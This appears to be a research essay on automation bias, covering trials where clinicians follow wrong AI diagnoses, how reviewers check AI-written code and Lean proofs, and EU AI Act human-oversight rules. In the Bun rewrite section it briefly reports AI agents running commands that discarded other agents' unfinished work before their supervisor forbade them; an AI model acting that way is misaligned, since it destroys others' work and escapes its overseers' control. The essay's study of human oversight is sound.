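Doctors also accept wrong advice from language models and from AI that reads mammograms. Human review probably works less well for most other AI outputs than it does for ECGs, because an ECG fits on one page and a trained reader can check it in about a minute. The main exceptions are outputs that software can test, such as computer code and formal proofs.

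### Doctors advised by a language model

The trial closest to the ECG experiments is Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan took part in the summer of 2025. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from the language model GPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. One group got the model's unaltered recommendations, and the other got recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases.

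The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

These averages understate the effect of the errors, because half of the second group's recommendations were also unaltered. If both groups did equally well on those, the second group's top diagnosis was right in about 62% of the altered cases, 29 points below the first group. If the errors affected only the physicians who consulted the model, the gap for those physicians was about 41 points.

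But this compares wrong advice with right advice. In the Brno ECG experiment, the same comparison gave a gap of 47 points, of which about 39 were the benefit doctors missed by not getting right advice and only 8 were harm from wrong advice. Qazi and colleagues had no group without AI, so nobody can separate missed benefit from harm in their gap.

Another trial suggests that missing help could account for much of the gap between scores with right and wrong advice. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians in Pakistan, also trained in AI, worked on up to six cases in 75 minutes. Those with a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without. Qazi's physicians scored about 62% on the altered cases, by the calculation above. If they would have scored 43% on their own, they did better even with the altered advice.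 The two trials may have used different cases, so this comparison doesn't estimate the harm, but a large gap doesn't have to mean that the wrong advice did much damage.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) replied to the trial with a different objection, that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. Two findings described earlier support them. Misleading patient histories lowered doctors' scores, and wrong advice reduced accuracy whether researchers attributed it to an AI or a person.

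To test the objection, researchers could give a third group the same altered recommendations but attribute them to a human colleague. If that group made as many errors, the physicians' trust in AI would not be the cause. A fourth group with no advice would show how many of the errors the physicians would have made anyway. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes a 2021 Japanese trial that included such a group. Half of its 22 physicians read 16 cases with an AI's list of ten diagnoses, which omitted the right one in eight cases, and the other half read them without a list.

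Whether doctors defer to AI in particular or to advice from anyone would matter for choosing a remedy, since a course on the weaknesses of AI can do little about a general tendency to accept advice. The distinction matters less to a hospital that relies on doctors to catch a machine's errors, because an accepted error reaches the patient either way. A program can also repeat the same mistake for every patient with the same misleading feature, while a colleague's mistaken opinion usually affects only a few.

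Every physician in Qazi's trial had taken the 20-hour AI course, and the problem still occurred. Because there was no untrained group for comparison, the trial does not show whether the course helped.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

An ECG program prints a diagnosis without explaining it. Newer systems can explain their answers, which might help a reviewer find a mistake or make the mistake more convincing.

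Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2022 and early 2023 with clinicians at hospitals in 13 American states. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (AHRQ PSNet, 2024) summarizes the study. The clinicians diagnosed the cause of breathing failure in written cases with chest X-rays. The Hospitalist reports that the study randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without. The AI was systematically biased in some cases. The accuracy figures come from AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

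| AI's predictions | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 73.0% | |
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Unlike Qazi's study, this one had a baseline without AI, so the 11-point fall shows that the biased AI made clinicians perform worse, rather than just failing to help them. Explanations did not significantly reduce the fall. Without explanations, the standard AI added 2.9 points and the biased AI took away 11.3, so these clinicians would have been better off without AI once the bias affected more than about 20% of cases. The equivalent figure for the residents reading ECGs in the 2003 trial was 64%.

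Those were older models with simpler explanations. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations from GPT-4 on 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats.

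| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's accuracy | Gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five diagnoses, most likely first | 65% for the first | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

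Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify the model's errors. The last column does not support this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. The reasoning group probably did better partly because GPT-4 was right more often in that format, and partly because the reasoning made radiologists more willing to accept its right answers. The reasoning group still did better after statistical adjustment for whether the advice was right, which fits the second explanation.

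The list of five did worst, although Novotny and colleagues recommended listing several diagnoses on the basis of their Brno experiment. The list in Brno always included the right diagnosis, whereas GPT-4's omitted it in a fifth of cases, and radiologists could tell from the order of GPT-4's list which answer to prefer.

*Augmentation or erosion* describes the concern that fluent language worsens automation bias as plausible but untested. A study by Song and colleagues, published in August 2026, supports that concern. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest imaging cases with suggestions from language models. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, better-argued explanations made readers less likely to reject a right suggestion but multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong one by 1.71. At that rate, a reader who would otherwise accept 30% of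 wrong suggestions would accept about 42%. In one case, a model wrongly diagnosed a chest wall mass as a synovial sarcoma, a rare cancer, and described the scan persuasively. Four of five readers accepted the diagnosis.

Visual explanations did better than written ones. In an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in Milan, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times: alone, with an AI's rating, and with the rating plus a heatmap of the areas that influenced it. The researchers had changed 30% of the AI's ratings by one step on the standard scale of suspicion. Radiologists who saw an altered rating first followed it in 36.1% of cases. When they rated the mammogram before seeing the AI's rating, they switched from a correct rating to the altered one in 33.9% of cases. Heatmaps cut these rates to 17.8% and 17.2%.

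The 33.9% is strong evidence of induced errors, because the radiologists had already got those cases right. But one step on the scale is a small difference, and some radiologists might have changed their minds on a second look anyway.

The effect of the heatmaps is less certain, because the radiologists always saw them in the third round, after reading the same mammograms twice. The heatmaps also presumably came from the AI's own analysis, while the researchers had changed its ratings by hand. A mismatch between the two could have alerted the radiologists that something was wrong. When an AI makes a real mistake, its heatmap may highlight the area that caused the mistake.

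### Does expertise protect reviewers elsewhere?

Expertise protected people more clearly in some of these experiments than in the ECG studies. Song and colleagues found that greater expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion. In Milan, the two least experienced radiologists followed altered ratings in 41.7% of cases and the two most experienced did so in 30.0%, but groups of two are too small to establish a difference.

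*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gap. Twenty radiology residents in Turkey read 15 invented breast imaging reports, each with an AI's estimate of cancer risk. Wrong estimates were typically off by about 40 percentage points. The table shows how often residents recommended the right next step.

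| Residents | AI's estimate right | AI's estimate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Years 4 and 5, after breast imaging training | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The senior residents may have resisted so well because the cases were easy to check. The residents read written descriptions of the findings, not images, so anyone who knew the rules for managing each finding could work out the answer without the AI. An overreader looking for small P waves has to find the evidence in the tracing before interpreting it.

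The junior residents followed many of the wrong estimates, even though their median confidence in them was only 3 on a five-point scale, compared with 4 for right ones. For cancers that the AI rated too low, the share in which they chose the right next step fell from 92% to 48%. The study had no group without AI, so some of this fall may again reflect the lack of correct AI help rather than the effect of wrong estimates.

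### What replaces reading when there is too much to read?

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Anthropic owns Bun, and its Claude model wrote the new code under the supervision of Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner. The old program had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the translation took 11 days, or about 48,700 lines a day. The finished change added 1,009,272 lines. To read all of them in 11 days at one second a line, Sumner would have needed more than 25 hours a day.

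Sumner read a lot of the new code beside the old, but mainly relied on other checks:

- Bun already had a test suite of about 60,000 tests, which make more than a million separate checks of the program's behavior. The tests did not depend on the language Bun was written in, so the same ones could run on the new version. Sumner confirmed that the agents had not skipped or deleted any.
- The Rust compiler rejects many kinds of mistakes before a program can run. It found about 16,000 errors, which the agents then fixed.
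- At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code, with instructions to assume it was wrong. They saw the change but not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it.
- Sumner tried the process on three of the 1,448 files first. When agents made mistakes, Sumner changed the process that produced the code instead of correcting the code by hand.

The third check resembles a second independent reading. Withholding the writer's reasoning keeps a persuasive explanation from influencing the reviewers, which was the danger in the study by Song and colleagues. But the writer and the reviewers were copies of the same model, so they may have shared blind spots.

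The translation introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One line, for example, added a file to a list while checking the result. It always ran in Zig, but Rust left it out of the released version of the program, so a feature that updates web pages during development stopped working in some projects. An engineer comparing the two versions could easily have approved the line because it matched the original.

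Nobody knows what share of the errors these checks caught. The 19 faults are only those that someone noticed, just as an ECG archive records only the errors that doctors corrected. But people often complain about faults in a widely used program.

People still have to read some of the code. Prisma, a company that uses the new version, found that it worked better than the old one but says the translated code still needs review in small pieces. The compiler can show where reading matters most, because it rules out many memory errors outside sections marked "unsafe". Those sections make up about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust, and an engineer could read them in seven and a half hours at one second a line.

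Few projects start with such good tests. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely argues that the method needs tests so thorough that passing them means the program works, and a motivated engineer who knows the program very well. Without those tests, a team would have to rely much more on reading the code, and people could not read it as fast as the agents write it.

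#### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical proofs written in a language such as Lean need even less reading. Lean's core is a small program that checks whether each step follows from earlier steps and accepted axioms. If the proof passes, a mathematician does not have to read or understand it, however long it is. Unlike software tests, which check a program only on chosen inputs, a proof covers every case in its statement.

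The mathematician still has to check that the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 minus 5 equals 0, so a statement with subtraction can look familiar but mean something else. The mathematician also has to check that nobody has added an unproved assumption. Both checks usually involve far less text than the proof itself.

Nothing comparable exists for an ECG. A program can confirm that a PR interval exceeds 200 milliseconds, but it cannot certify that a patient has atrial fibrillation.

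### How ECG review compares with other kinds

The table compares ECGs with language model answers, code and the actions of AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task in a series of steps, such as editing files or sending messages. In the last column, "flatters" means that people would probably catch a larger share of errors on ECGs than on the other kind of output, and "understates" means they would probably catch a smaller share.

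| | ECG readings | Language model answers | Code | Agents' actions | The ECG record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed to check | About a minute, on one page | Often minutes, with other sources | Minutes to days | A long log to read, sometimes after the damage | Flatters |
| A true answer | Expert opinion for most rhythms | A fact to look up, or none | Tests, if someone has written them | Visible results, but disputes about what the user wanted | Understates for well-tested code; flatters for open-ended answers |
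| Volume | About 160 a day at Cedars-Sinai | Limited mainly by cost | Up to tens of thousands of lines a day | Many a minute, if agents work in parallel | Flatters |
| Whether errors look wrong | Sometimes | Seldom, if the writing is fluent | Often not | Each step can look reasonable | Flatters |
| Reviewer's skill relative to the machine | Cardiologists better than older software | Reviewer often weaker | Varies; the engineer may know the program better | Varies; the user knows the goal better | Flatters if the machine is stronger; understates if the reviewer knows more |

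How much checking people can justify depends partly on how long each check takes. In the trial with 58 Pakistani physicians, a case took about ten minutes with or without the language model. In the earlier example of a doctor checking software that is wrong 1% of the time, finding one error took 56 minutes at 30 seconds a reading. At ten minutes a case, finding one would take 18.5 hours.

Having a correct answer to check against helps reviewers as well as researchers. Overreaders seldom learn about the errors they miss, but an engineer whose code fails a test finds out within minutes and can look for similar mistakes. For an open-ended answer, such as advice on a business decision, two competent reviewers may disagree about whether there is an error.

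If a person has to approve everything, approval becomes a formality when there is too much to review. At the peak, Bun's agents saved 58 sets of changes in one minute. Nobody could have judged each of them, so a rule requiring human approval would have led people to approve changes they hadn't evaluated.

Agents can also act before anyone reviews what they are doing. About two minutes after Sumner set Bun's agents to work on all 1,448 files, some began running commands that set aside or discarded others' unfinished work. Sumner then forbade those commands. Review can also come too late when a cardiologist signs an ECG reading a day late, but an ECG program cannot prescribe a drug itself.

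Errors may be harder to spot in a language model's summary than in a machine's ECG reading. An ECG page shows the reviewer the raw evidence alongside the machine's answer, whereas the reviewer of a summary may not have opened the original document. That reviewer can judge whether the summary is coherent, but not whether it is accurate.

The reviewer's skill relative to the machine's may be the most important difference. In the European test, cardiologists outscored the programs, so the overread had a stronger reader checking a weaker one. In the trial with 58 physicians, the language model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, and those physicians scored almost 29 points higher than the ones who worked without it. A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine should usually defer to it when they disagree, but a reviewer who defers catches few of its errors.

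In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. If specialists don't need the model's help, they may be better able to check it, but there are fewer of them.

### How often do people overrule AI at work?

A company can easily count how often its staff accept, edit or reject an AI's output. This count, like an ECG edit rate, does not show which outputs were wrong.

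*Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (Mahdavi, White and colleagues, 2026) reports on a British trial of AI for stress echocardiograms, which are ultrasound films of the heart under exertion. The AI and the cardiologists agreed in 60% of 854 cases, but the AI did not rate 222 scans because of poor image quality. Among the 625 cases in which both gave a definite answer, they agreed in 512, or 82%.

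The AI rated 74 of those 625 patients as high risk, and the cardiologists found no sign of disease in 36 of them (49%). It rated 551 as low risk, and the cardiologists disagreed about 77 (14%). Nurses in Northern Ireland also disagreed more often with a computer's alarms than with its all-clears. People could disagree more with alarms without being more skeptical of them, because if few patients have the disease, a larger share of alarms than all-clears will be wrong even with a fairly accurate program.

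Some of these disagreements may not involve any error. The cardiologists looked for parts of the heart wall that moved poorly under stress, while the AI estimated the risk that an artery had narrowed by at least 70%. A patient could have either problem without the other.

Mahdavi and colleagues also asked 61 British consultants how confident they would have to be in their own diagnosis to disregard an AI that contradicted it. Their average answers ranged from 65% to 69%. Under the deferral rule above, that threshold suits an AI that is right about two-thirds of the time when it contradicts them, but it is too low for one that is right 90% of the time.

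The consultants who trusted AI more set a higher threshold, by about 8 points per step on a five-point trust scale. The researchers call this paradoxical, but it follows from the rule. Survey answers may also differ from what people do when they have a queue of scans to report.

### What do laws on human oversight assume?

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, a category that includes systems used for hiring, credit scoring and education. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of "automation bias", their possible tendency to rely too much on the output.

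These duties do not apply yet. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), they begin on December 2, 2027, for standalone systems and on August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. The Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL lists human oversight among the duties that an amending law postponed in July 2026. The original date for standalone systems was August 2, 2026. AI that reads ECGs would normally come under the 2028 date because it is medical device software.

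A separate duty already applies, which requires companies to support AI literacy among the staff who use these systems.

Article 14 relies heavily on people being aware of automation bias, but the evidence that awareness protects them is poor. Warnings did not prevent the bias in the prescribing experiment, nor did training and instructions in the studies Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed. Qazi's physicians still followed wrong advice after being trained.

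The article also assumes that the overseer can recognize a wrong output and has time to look for one. It sets no minimum correction rate. For some uses of AI to identify people from their faces or other bodily features, it requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This is close to independent double reading, except that both people know the AI's result.

Ben Green criticized such rules more broadly in a 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He argued that the policies therefore do harm by making a faulty algorithm seem safe and shifting the blame for its errors to the person who was supposed to catch them. He proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that its use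 is justified and that the planned form of oversight works.

The ECG studies are only partial evidence about human review of other AI outputs. Review had some value: doctors corrected more than half of the false readings of atrial fibrillation in the field studies, and cardiologists' review at the Mayo Clinic cut unacceptable interpretations by a net 56%. But these reviewers were experts checking a familiar test, and they were often better at reading it than the software was. Even so, the results varied widely between settings.

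Another reply is that abolishing the human check would not improve the algorithm, and that someone must still be able to stop it and answer to the people it affects, even if that person misses many individual errors. Johann Laux, writing about the AI Act in 2023, accepted that overseers are unreliable and proposed designing institutions on the assumption that they will fail, much as democracies put checks on officials.

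Both replies are compatible with Green's demand for evidence. For ECGs, meeting that demand would mean that before a hospital relies on its overreaders, it measures how many of the computer's errors they correct.
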